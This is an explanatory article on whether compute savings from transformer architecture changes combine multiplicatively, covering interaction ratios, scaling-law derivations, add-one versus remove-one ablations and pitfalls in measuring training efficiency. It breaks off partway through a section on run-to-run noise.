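# Do compute savings from transformer architecture changes multiply?

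## Architecture changes and the compute they save

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since has been a version of it. Researchers have changed the normalisation, the encoding of word order, the function inside the feed-forward layers and the code that runs attention, and they credit many of these changes with cutting the compute a model needs to reach a given quality. People who write histories or forecasts of AI progress want one figure for all the changes together, and the easy way to get it is to multiply the savings factors reported for each change.

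### What a transformer computes, and what training costs

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smaller of the two original transformers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a language model, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and those before it, turns the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward block then applies the same small network to each vector separately. A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a steady range.

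The model's parameters are the entries of all its matrices, and training adjusts them. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, works backwards to find which way each parameter should move, and moves them all a little. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each, which took 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

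The usual measure is validation loss, the model's average error on text held back from training. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 5.3 means the model is about as unsure as someone picking among 200 equally likely tokens (e to the power 5.3 is about 200). At a loss of 3, the number is about 20. The loss has a floor above zero because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put this floor at 1.9 for the web text they trained on. A better method or a bigger budget can remove only the part of the loss above the floor, called the reducible loss.

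Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and the standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. On the way forward, each parameter multiplies one number and the result goes into a sum, which makes two operations. The way back costs about twice as much, because each layer needs two further matrix products of the same size, one to pass the error down to the layer below and one to find the change to the layer's own parameters. Two plus four is six. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the rule for a short extra round of training on a model with 6 billion parameters: 2,000 steps of 128 sequences of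 1,024 tokens make about 262 million tokens, and so roughly 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the text rather than the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the approximation by measuring the operations in one batch with a profiler and scaling up. Either way, an architecture change lowers the count only if the model reaches the same loss with fewer tokens, fewer parameters or less arithmetic per token, not if it does the same arithmetic faster.

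### What each change alters

Five changes come up again and again in this literature. The years are those in which each form appeared.

| Part of the model | Older form | Newer form |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation formula | LayerNorm (2016) | RMSNorm (2019) |
| Place of normalisation | after each block (2017) | before each block (by 2020) |
| Positional encoding | sinusoidal (2017) | rotary (2021) |
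| Feed-forward activation | GeLU (2016) | SwiGLU (2020) |
| Attention code | ordinary (2017) | fused, as in FlashAttention (2022) |

The newer forms are now common. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all modern large language models use RMSNorm, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

**Normalisation formula.** LayerNorm takes a vector, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

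$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Here d is the number of entries, μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. With γ at 1 and β at 0, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). If the mean is already zero, the two give the same result. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesized that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling and that recentring is dispensable. They found that RMSNorm reduced running time by 7 to 64 percent across several kinds of network, with comparable quality. In one older translation network, a thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm. These savings are in wall-clock time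 and don't translate directly into FLOPs.

**Place of normalisation.** The original transformer normalises after each block, once the residual connection has added the input back. The later arrangement normalises the input on its way into the block and leaves the residual path alone:

$$\text{after: } \text{Norm}(x + \text{Block}(x)) \qquad \text{before: } x + \text{Block}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

People call these post-norm and pre-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traced the difference to the start of training, when a post-norm model has large gradients near its output. Such a model needs a warm-up, a period in which the step size rises slowly from near zero, or training becomes unstable. Pre-norm models can do without one. However, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), post-norm models usually perform better once they have converged. If so, the saving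 from pre-norm should depend on how far into training it is measured.

**Positional encoding.** Attention alone ignores word order, so the model needs some marker of position. The sinusoidal method adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector before the first layer. Rotary encoding works inside attention, where it treats the query and key vectors as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, the angle between them shifts by (m − n)θ, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rotation adds no learned parameters and negligible computation. However, *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*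 (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual code, which splits vectors apart and merges them again, has a noticeable overhead on real hardware.

**Feed-forward activation.** The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. SwiGLU multiplies the input by two different matrices, applies another smooth function (Swish) to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry before applying the final matrix. One result acts as a gate, scaling each entry of the other. The extra matrix adds parameters, so a fair test has to count them, as Gundlach and colleagues do. Their older comparison model uses GeLU,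 which makes it slightly more modern in this respect than the 2017 transformer.

**Attention code.** FlashAttention, the best-known fused kernel, computes attention in chunks that fit in a processor's fast memory, so it spends less time moving data. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts it among the more efficient implementations of mathematically equivalent operations. It is listed here because people credit it with saving compute, but it mainly saves time.

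### Gain, product and interaction ratio

Researchers compare such different changes by their compute-equivalent gain, or gain for short. The gain is the compute that the old method needs to reach a target loss, divided by the compute that the new method needs to reach the same loss.

Suppose an old model reaches a loss of 3.5 after 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. With change A it needs only 3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 2. With change B instead, it needs 2 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 3. The natural guess for a model with both changes is that B cuts the compute to a third whether or not A has already halved it. The gains would then multiply to 2 × 3 = 6, and the model would need 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The savings can't be added, because A saves half of the original compute and B saves two thirds, which together are more than the whole.

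Training the model with both changes gives the combined gain, and the comparison takes one division:

$$\text{interaction ratio} = \frac{\text{combined gain}}{\text{product of separate gains}}$$

If the model with both changes actually needs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the combined gain is 4 and the interaction ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means that the gains multiply exactly. If the ratio is below 1, the gains are sub-multiplicative, meaning that the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. If it is above 1, the combined gain is larger than that product, so each change increases the gain from the other.

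Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the term, compare two versions with the same training compute C. They take the performance that the improved version reaches and ask how much compute C′ the plain version would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. They noticed that starting instead from the plain version's performance, and asking how much less compute the improved version needs to match it, can give a different answer. The two answers agree if the gain is the same at every scale. If it grows or shrinks with compute (a scale-dependent gain), they differ, and a single number is incomplete without the loss or the compute at which it was measured. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute and treat any single figure as one point on that function.

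### Where the habit of multiplying comes from

Gundlach and colleagues write that conventional theory assumes most algorithmic gains multiply, and they illustrate this with their own example, in which gains of 2× and 3× combine to make 6×. They cite Davidson and colleagues, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, for the assumption, but that is not quite the view in either paper.

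Davidson and colleagues come close to rejecting the idea that gains multiply, but they study techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. They describe the product of the individual gains as what "one might naively expect" from combining techniques. They suspect that the true combined gain is much lower when several techniques serve the same task, because multiplying many such gains would soon give an implausibly large number. They say they lack the data to settle the question, because few studies report both the individual and the combined results.

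Gains do multiply in one case, that of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained in two stages to follow instructions. The first stage, training on human demonstrations, improved people's ratings of its answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. The second, training on human preferences, improved on the first by more than a 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiply the two to get a gain of more than 3,900-fold, though they consider this too optimistic as a measure of the model's general ability. Because the second gain was measured with the first stage already in place, multiplying the two requires each gain to hold at other scales. When both gains come from separate tests on the old model, multiplying them also requires the second change to help as much with the first as without it, which is doubtful.

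Ho and colleagues fit one smooth exponential trend to the results of some 230 language models and use it to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance fell. They don't multiply the gains from separate innovations. They say their method can't give reliable estimates for specific innovations and that experiments would suit that purpose better. They do multiply the total algorithmic gain, an estimated 22,000-fold, by the growth in physical compute to get effective compute. They also estimate that the transformer itself gave about a 7-fold gain, and express this as roughly 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale (log 7 divided by log 20,000). This calculation is the closest either paper comes to assuming that savings from separate innovations multiply, since a logarithmic share makes sense only if the total is a product and the transformer is one of its factors.

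So the citation matches how these papers calculate combined gains better than it matches anything they claim. They seem to multiply mostly because each improvement is expressed as a multiplier, and when the improvements have only been measured separately, there is little else to do with the numbers. Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that multiplying overstates combined gains, still multiply where they have no joint measurement. To estimate the total gain at small scale, they multiply their own combined result by literature estimates of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This raises their estimate almost tenfold, on the assumption that these three improvements don't interact with the rest or with one another.

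If a transformer uses several of these changes, how close is the combined gain to the product of the separate gains, and is the difference large enough to change a forecast?

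## When separate savings should multiply, in theory

Savings measured one after another, each on top of the last, always multiply as a matter of arithmetic. Whether savings measured separately on the original model also multiply depends on how loss falls as compute grows and how each change alters that curve.

### Gains measured one after another

Call the compute needed to reach the target loss $c_0$ for the old model, $c_A$ with change A, $c_B$ with change B and $c_{AB}$ with both. If a researcher adds A first and then B, the gain from A is $c_0/c_A$ and the gain from B is $c_A/c_{AB}$. When we multiply them, the cost in the middle cancels:

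$$\frac{c_0}{c_A}\times\frac{c_A}{c_{AB}}=\frac{c_0}{c_{AB}}$$

In the earlier example, the old model needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 3 × 10¹⁸ with A, 2 × 10¹⁸ with B and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ with both. Adding A and then B gives gains of 2 and 2, while adding B first gives gains of 3 and 1.33. Either way, the product is 4, the combined gain. The intermediate compute figures cancel in the same way for any number of changes in any order, even if some changes increase the compute needed.

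The order does affect how much credit each change gets. A gets a factor of 2 if it comes first and 1.33 if it comes second. One way to assign credit is to average over the orders, as the Shapley value does in game theory. Ho and colleagues used it to divide progress in language models between algorithms and scaling. Here the geometric averages are 1.63 for A and 2.45 for B, which again multiply to 4. Such shares always multiply to the combined gain, so they can't be used to test whether the changes interact.

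In separate tests both gains start from $c_0$, so nothing cancels. Written in terms of these costs, the interaction ratio turns out to compare two gains from B:

$$\text{interaction ratio}=\frac{c_0/c_{AB}}{(c_0/c_A)(c_0/c_B)}=\frac{c_A/c_{AB}}{c_0/c_B}=\frac{\text{gain from B with A}}{\text{gain from B without A}}$$

In the example this is 2/3, or 0.67. Swapping A and B gives 1.33/2, which is also 0.67. So if A reduces the value of B by a third, B must reduce the value of A by a third. An experiment therefore needs to test whether B is worth the same with A as without it.

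Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained a set of models in which the savings from two changes roughly multiply. One change added a step between blocks that normalises the vectors and adds back the output of an earlier block. The other made the model deeper. At the loss that a standard transformer reaches with 10²⁰ FLOPs, the extra step alone had a gain of 1.25, depth alone about 1.08, and the two together 1.34. The step's gain was therefore nearly the same on the standard model (1.25) as on the deeper one (1.34/1.08, or 1.24), although the deeper model applies it in one more place.

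The compute terms cancel only if every gain in the chain is measured at the same target loss on the same text. If one paper measures A at a loss of 3.5 and another measures B on top of A at a loss of 3.0, the compute needed with A alone is different in the two measurements, so it doesn't cancel. Gains taken from different papers will often have this problem.

It is also easy to mistake a chain, which starts from the baseline and adds each change on top of the earlier ones, for a set of separate tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls such a chain "add-one-in", whereas an add-one test here goes back to the old model before each new change. Davidson and colleagues reproduce a chain for AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, in which six additions raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 percent. The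 fourth addition made the largest difference, from 6.8 to 10.6 percent, but the chain doesn't show what it would have done without the three before it. The gains in a chain like this multiply to the combined gain whether or not the changes are independent.

### What a power law implies

Over a wide range of budgets, the reducible loss of a well-tuned model follows a power law in training compute C:

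$$\text{reducible loss}=k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The coefficient k sets the height of the curve and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. With α = 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues fitted for their modern transformer, doubling compute cuts the reducible loss by 6.2 percent, and using ten times as much cuts it by 19 percent.

The simplest kind of improvement acts as a constant factor on compute. According to the essay *Compute Multipliers* (2023), a discovery that raises efficiency by 20 percent at all model scales is like suddenly having 20 percent more GPUs. A second discovery of the same kind adds 20 percent to the enlarged fleet, for a total of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. In the formula, such a change replaces C with gC, where g is its gain, and two of them give

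$$k\,(g_A\,g_B\,C)^{-\alpha}=k\,g_A^{-\alpha}\,g_B^{-\alpha}\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The gains multiply at every scale and every target loss. On the loss curve, each change lowers k by a fixed percentage and leaves α alone. This also lets us convert a cut in loss into a gain in compute. If a change removes a fraction p of the reducible loss,

$$\text{gain}=\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = 0.093, the power 1/α is about 10.8, so a 1 percent cut in reducible loss multiplies the compute gain by about 1.11. A 5 percent cut multiplies it by 1.74, and a 10 percent cut by 3.1. The same power amplifies small measurement errors. At a validation loss of 3, with a floor of 1.9, the reducible loss is 1.1, and an error of 0.01 in the measured loss shifts the gain by about 10 percent.

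The exchange rate also depends on α. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that α is one sixth at the best split between model size and data. If so, a 1 percent cut would be worth only 6 percent of compute.

This derivation assumes that B multiplies compute by $g_B$ whether or not A is present, which is most of what we wanted to find out. That assumption is stronger than assuming each gain stays constant across scales. Suppose that, at every scale, A alone and B alone each have a gain of 2, and both together have a gain of 3. All four models then follow power laws with the same α, but the interaction ratio is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. So equal exponents don't show that gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for an early and a modern transformer, but the product of the separate gains did not equal the combined gain.

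**Changes to the exponent.** A change that raises α makes the curve steeper, so its gain grows with compute. The savings from such a change, B, can still multiply with those from a change of the simple kind, A. If A has the same effect as ten times more compute on any curve, it saves a factor of ten at the target loss whether or not B has made the curve steeper. The savings don't multiply if A instead removes a fixed share of the reducible loss. A 10 percent cut in reducible loss saves a factor of 4.5 in compute when α is 0.07 but 3.1 when α is 0.093, because on a steeper curve the old method needs less extra compute to make up the same difference. These two kinds of change can't be told apart with a single exponent.

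Two changes that each raise the exponent save less compute together than the product of their separate gains, even if their increases to the exponent add exactly. Suppose the old exponent is 0.08 and each change adds 0.01, giving 0.10 with both. Suppose also that all the loss curves cross at some small compute budget, and that the old model reaches the target loss at 10,000 times that budget. With one change, the model needs about 3,600 times the crossing budget, a gain of 2.8. With both, it needs about 1,600 times, a gain of 6.3. The product of the separate gains is 7.7, so the interaction ratio is 0.81. The gains fall short of multiplying because the logarithm of the compute needed, in multiples of the crossing budget, is proportional to 1/α, and each equal increase in the exponent α reduces 1/α by less than the one before.

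Researchers disagree about how often this case arises. *Neural Scaling Universality* holds that exponents are fixed and that better architectures or data change the coefficients. Chen and colleagues describe a similar view as the conventional wisdom but report exceptions to it. The gain from their extra normalising step rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 1.25 at 10²⁰. They also tried growing the model partway through training, which improved the exponent by about the same factor with or without the extra step.

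**Changes that help only parameters or only data.** Behind the power law in compute there is usually a law with two terms, one for the number of parameters N and one for the number of training tokens D:

$$\text{reducible loss}=k_N N^{-\alpha_N}+k_D D^{-\alpha_D}$$

Compute is proportional to N × D. If the researcher splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the loss is again a single power law in compute, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives its exponent as $\alpha_N\alpha_D/(\alpha_N+\alpha_D)$. If both exponents are one third, the compute exponent is one sixth. A change that raises only one of the two exponents also raises the compute exponent, so the previous case applies.

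If a change makes each parameter as effective as two, the researcher can halve the model, keep the tokens the same and reach the same loss with half the compute, so the gain is exactly 2. A change that makes each token as effective as two also has a gain of 2, and the two changes together have a gain of 4. Ho and colleagues rely on this multiplication when they add the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data to get the growth rate of effective compute.

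This only works if the researcher adjusts the size of the model. Many experiments keep it fixed and count training steps, as Sanderson and colleagues do. Suppose both exponents are one third and the old model's reducible loss is 1, half from each term. A change that makes each parameter worth two shrinks the parameter term from 0.5 to 0.40. The model can then reach the same loss with a data term of 0.60 instead of 0.50, which takes 57 percent of the tokens, a gain of 1.76. A second such change shrinks the parameter term to 0.31, and the model needs 39 percent of the original tokens, a combined gain of 2.6. The product of the separate gains is 3.1. The combined gain is smaller even though the changes don't conflict, because the first leaves less of the parameter term for the second to remove, and at a fixed size the saving can only come from using fewer tokens. If the researcher had shrunk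 the model, the two gains would have multiplied exactly.

### When each gain depends on compute

A scale-dependent gain changes in size as other savings shrink the compute budget. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an algorithm with a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 1,000 at 10²⁵. If another improvement has already reduced the compute a model needs, it is unclear which figure applies.

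The definition in Gundlach and colleagues settles it. They write f(C) for the gain from the first change, meaning that the old model trained with compute C matches the changed model trained with C/f(C). Let g be the gain from the second change on top of the first. By the time the second change comes in, the budget is already down to C/f(C), so that is where we have to evaluate g:

$$\text{combined gain}(C)=f(C)\times g\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)$$

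Gundlach and colleagues derive one such function for a change in how developers divide a budget between model size and training text. The older rule, named after Kaplan, put more of any extra compute into model size, while the newer one, named after the Chinchilla model, increases both together. Assuming the Chinchilla law is true, they calculate that the gain from switching is about 1.5 for a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs under the older rule, 1.0 at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. Because the gain falls before it rises, a simple change of exponent can't describe it.

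Suppose that moving from an older type of network to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule saves a factor of 10 at a budget of 10²³ FLOPs. The transformer then needs 10²² FLOPs, and at that budget switching to Chinchilla's rule saves a further factor of 3.4, so the combined saving is a factor of 34. At 10²³ FLOPs the switch to Chinchilla's rule saves a factor of 7.3, so measuring both savings at that budget would give 73, more than double the right answer. If the second change saved less at larger budgets, the same mistake would underestimate the combined saving.

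Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's budget, which reverses the rule. Under their convention, we measure the later change's gain at the final budget, and the earlier change's gain at the larger budget the model would have needed without the later change. Both conventions use the same cancelling identity as before, but label the gains by budget instead of target loss. If all the gains refer to the same loss, we can multiply them directly.

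### Adding a change or taking one away

So far "separate" has meant adding one change to the old model. Researchers often take one change out of the new model instead, which is a remove-one test. Sanderson and colleagues added changes to an old model, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly took them out of a new one. In a remove-one test, the gain from A is the compute needed with only B divided by the compute needed with both changes, $c_B/c_{AB}$. The two kinds of test can give gains with very different products for the same pair of changes. The table shows two made-up cases, with compute in arbitrary units.

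| | Overlap | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with neither change | 100 | 100 |
| Cost with A only | 50 | 90 |
| Cost with B only | 50 | 90 |
| Cost with both | 40 | 40 |
| Combined gain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Add-one product | 4 | 1.23 |
| Remove-one product | 1.56 | 5.06 |

In the overlap case, either change alone halves the compute needed, so the add-one product is 2 × 2 = 4. But the two changes save much of the same compute, so removing either one from the finished model only raises the compute from 40 to 50, and the remove-one product is 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. In the case of mutual dependence, each change does little without the other. Adding either one alone gives a gain of 100/90, or 1.11, but removing either one from the finished model raises the compute from 40 to 90, so its gain measured that way is 2.25. The combined gain is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them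 apart.

A claim that savings are sub-multiplicative can therefore mean different things, depending on how the separate gains were measured. A combined gain below their product suggests overlap if they come from add-one tests, but mutual dependence, which is nearly the opposite, if they come from remove-one tests. In the right-hand column, the combined gain of 2.5 is half the remove-one product and twice the add-one product. The interaction ratio, which uses the add-one product, is 0.63 for the overlap case and 2.03 for the mutual-dependence case.

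The two products are tied together. For two changes,

$$\frac{c_0^2}{c_A c_B}\times\frac{c_A c_B}{c_{AB}^2}=\left(\frac{c_0}{c_{AB}}\right)^2$$

so the add-one product times the remove-one product is the square of the combined gain. In the table, 4 × 1.56 and 1.23 × 5.06 both come to 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. The combined gain therefore always lies between the two products (or equals both, if the changes don't interact), and either product follows from the other once we know the combined gain.

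With more than two changes the relation still holds if only pairs interact. That means the combined gain is the add-one product, call it S, times one correction factor for each pair. Let P be all those factors multiplied together, so the combined gain is S × P. Taking a change out of the full model loses its own gain and also its factor with each of the others. Across all the remove-one tests every pair's factor comes up twice, once for each member, and the remove-one product is S × P². Then

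$$S\times SP^2=(SP)^2$$

For example, suppose three changes each give a gain of 2 alone, and each pair of changes multiplies the combined gain by a further 0.8. The add-one product, which multiplies the gains from adding each change alone, is 2³ = 8. The actual combined gain is 8 × 0.8³ ≈ 4.1. Removing any one change from the full set divides the gain by 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, so the remove-one product is 1.28³ ≈ 2.1.

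Architecture changes can be treated as players in a game whose payoff is the logarithm of the gain. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) calls a game 2-additive if every interaction among more than two players is zero.

This rule may not hold for real architecture changes. For example, three changes might save nothing singly or in pairs but halve the compute needed when all three are present. The combined gain is then 2, and the add-one product is 1. Removing any one of the three doubles the compute, so the remove-one product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The two products multiply to 8, but the square of the combined gain is 4. A mismatch too large to be noise means that three or more changes are interacting at once.

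A researcher who tests in only one direction and never compares the product with a joint result can't detect any of this. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which tests four components of a system for setting up simulations, notes that single-component tests in general need the fewest runs but can't separate a component's own effect from its interactions with other components. Training all 16 combinations of the four components would separate these effects but take many more runs.

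## How to measure a saving, for one change and for several

Every compute figure in these formulas comes from training runs, and whoever does the runs has to decide what to count, which old model to start from, what loss to aim for and how much to tune each model. A poor choice can shift a measured gain by as much as a real improvement would, and some poor choices make gains look sub-multiplicative when they aren't.

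### The unit

Steps are the easiest thing to count, and Sanderson and colleagues' step counts measure the saving correctly if both models do the same amount of arithmetic in each step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens instead. It compares eleven optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates), and good code can keep the newer ones' extra arithmetic below 10 percent per step.

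The shortcut is riskier for architecture changes. For example, a count of steps or tokens would miss the extra compute that SwiGLU's additional matrix uses. One remedy is to shrink another part of the model. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) added a gate to the attention block and compensated by narrowing the feed-forward layers from 1,408 to 1,240. The other remedy is to count every operation, as *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did for a baseline and 19 variants. All the variants came within 0.13 percent of the baseline, and with differences that small, it doesn't matter which of these units we use.

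The developer pays for computing hours, but the number of hours depends on the hardware and the code as well as the method. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) includes the Funnel Transformer, a variant that shortens the sequence as it passes through the layers. It needed 1.9 trillion operations, compared with 11.1 trillion for the standard model, but ran only 24 percent more steps per second.

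### The baseline

A badly tuned baseline can exaggerate the saving from a new method. Several optimiser papers had used the same baseline training recipe, with settings from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues retuned only its learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. On a model with 100 million parameters, this gave a speedup of up to 2×, as large as many of the new optimisers were reported to give. None of the alternatives gave a speedup of more than about 1.4× over well-tuned AdamW, the standard optimiser.

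*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including warm-up length, weight decay and batch size. It also calls for comparable effort in tuning the baseline and the new method, since a new method run with the old method's settings is at a disadvantage too.

A poorly tuned baseline causes a larger error when several changes are tested. Suppose the baseline needs 1.2 times the compute it would need if well tuned, while every variant is well tuned. Each separate gain is then too large by a factor of 1.2. With four changes, the product of the separate gains is too large by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, but the combined gain is too large by only 1.2. Dividing the combined gain by the product gives an interaction ratio of 0.58, even if the true gains multiply exactly.

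Comparing the baseline with other people's results is an easy way to check its tuning. Gundlach and colleagues note that their exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier study with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. A baseline whose loss falls much more slowly than in comparable studies probably needs more tuning.

### The target loss

The shared target has to be a loss that every variant can reach. Gundlach and colleagues used 5.3, the lowest loss that all their test models reached. This guarantees that every gain can be calculated, but the target then depends on the worst variant, and a good model passes 5.3 early in training.

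Sanderson and colleagues used the baseline's loss after 50,000 steps as the target. When a variant never reached that loss, they took the variant's own best loss and counted how many steps the baseline had needed to reach it. In their smaller model, the baseline finished at a loss of 3.799, and a variant with multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing keys and values, finished at 3.846. Its gain of 0.67 was therefore measured at a different target loss from the others. The figure is a reasonable description of that variant alone, but it shouldn't be multiplied with the gains from other changes.

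If two loss curves cross, the gain is above 1 at some targets and below 1 at others. Wen and colleagues found that the curves of different optimisers can cross several times during a single run as the learning rate falls, so a ranking from the middle of training may be wrong by the end. They recommend comparing only finished runs. If curves drawn through finished runs of different lengths also cross, the gain depends on scale, and the researcher should report it at several targets.

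Loss may also be the wrong thing to match. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant that replaces the softmax in attention (the function that makes the weights add up to one) with a sigmoid. Its validation loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its average score on twelve benchmarks was 16 points lower. They saw gaps like this mainly with changes to the output of attention, so loss is probably a fair target for most other changes. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) lists reliance on pretraining loss as a limitation of the experiments Josephson ran with Sanderson and colleagues.

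### The learning rate

Different architectures work best at different learning rates. *Cramming* (2022), which trained a BERT-style model on one graphics processor in a day, tested its improvements by resetting them in groups to the original recipe. But some minimal changes had to stay in place in every test, because the new, more aggressive learning-rate schedule depended on pre-norm and similar changes.

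Testing at a fixed learning rate takes much less compute and shows whether a developer can drop the change into an existing recipe. Zhao and colleagues tested every variant this way, and Sengupta tuned one rate for each optimiser and used it for all architectures. But a gain measured at a fixed rate combines the effect of the change with the effect of a poorly chosen rate. If the rate suits the old model, add-one tests understate the gains. If it suits the new model, the mismatched rate raises the loss of each variant in a remove-one test, and the separate gains come out too large. When the mismatch adds 0.02 to the loss, at a reducible loss of 1.4 and with α = 0.093, the effect is equivalent to about 16 percent of compute. Across four remove-one tests, that inflates the product of the gains by a factor of 1.8.

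For their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates, spaced by a factor of about 1.8, at each of eleven model sizes. Every trial used 5 percent of the full token budget. They fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the rate, took its lowest point as the best rate, and fitted a power law to predict the best rate at any size. For the tests of single components, they tried three rates and extended the range if the middle one wasn't the best. Extending it matters because when the best rate tested is at the edge of the range, the true best usually lies outside it. The short trials are a weaker point, since the best settings for a short run aren't always the best for a long one. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had to retune several settings when they lengthened their runs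 eightfold.

Tuning only the learning rate still leaves the loss higher than it could be. In one sweep by Wen and colleagues, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss of a small AdamW model from 3.298 to 3.263 at the same learning rate. With a loss floor of 1.9 and α = 0.093, that drop would be equivalent to using about 31 percent more compute, a larger gain than the 17 percent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for SwiGLU.

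### The schedule

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss. This distorts any gain read from a single loss curve. Suppose the baseline reaches the target loss at the end of its run, after its learning rate has fully decayed, while a better variant reaches the same loss halfway through its run, when its learning rate is still high. The variant would have reached the target sooner in a shorter run with its own decay, so the measured gain is too low.

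In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, rotary encoding had a gain of 1.87 in the smaller model, so the variant reached the target after about 26,700 of its 50,000 steps. The model with three changes had a gain of 3.48 and reached it after about 14,400. If the learning rate was falling over the whole run, the two models had different amounts of decay left when they reached the target, so the error won't cancel when we divide one gain by the other. The fallback for weak variants has the reverse problem, because the variant has finished its run and the baseline hasn't. In both cases the measured gain is too close to 1.

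The size of the error depends on how much the decay lowers the loss. If the reduction is 0.05 at a reducible loss of 1.9, a model trained without the decay needs about 32 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

The straightforward fix is to train a separate, complete run for each budget. An alternative that takes less compute is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase. Grigorev (2026) points out in *IMU-1*, a recipe for small language models, that checkpoints from the constant phase can be reused. One long run can then produce several finished models, each with its own short decay.

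Wen and colleagues found another economical method. They trained the AdamW baseline to completion at several data budgets D and fitted a curve to the final losses for each model size:

$$L(D)=a\,D^{-b}+e$$

For each new optimiser, they needed only its final loss. They solved the equation for the amount of data AdamW would have needed to reach that loss, and divided that by the amount the new optimiser had used. Both runs in the comparison have therefore completed their learning-rate decay.

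### Noise between runs

Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and often the order of the data, end at slightly different losses. An error δ in the loss changes the compute estimate by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha\times\text{reducible loss}}$$

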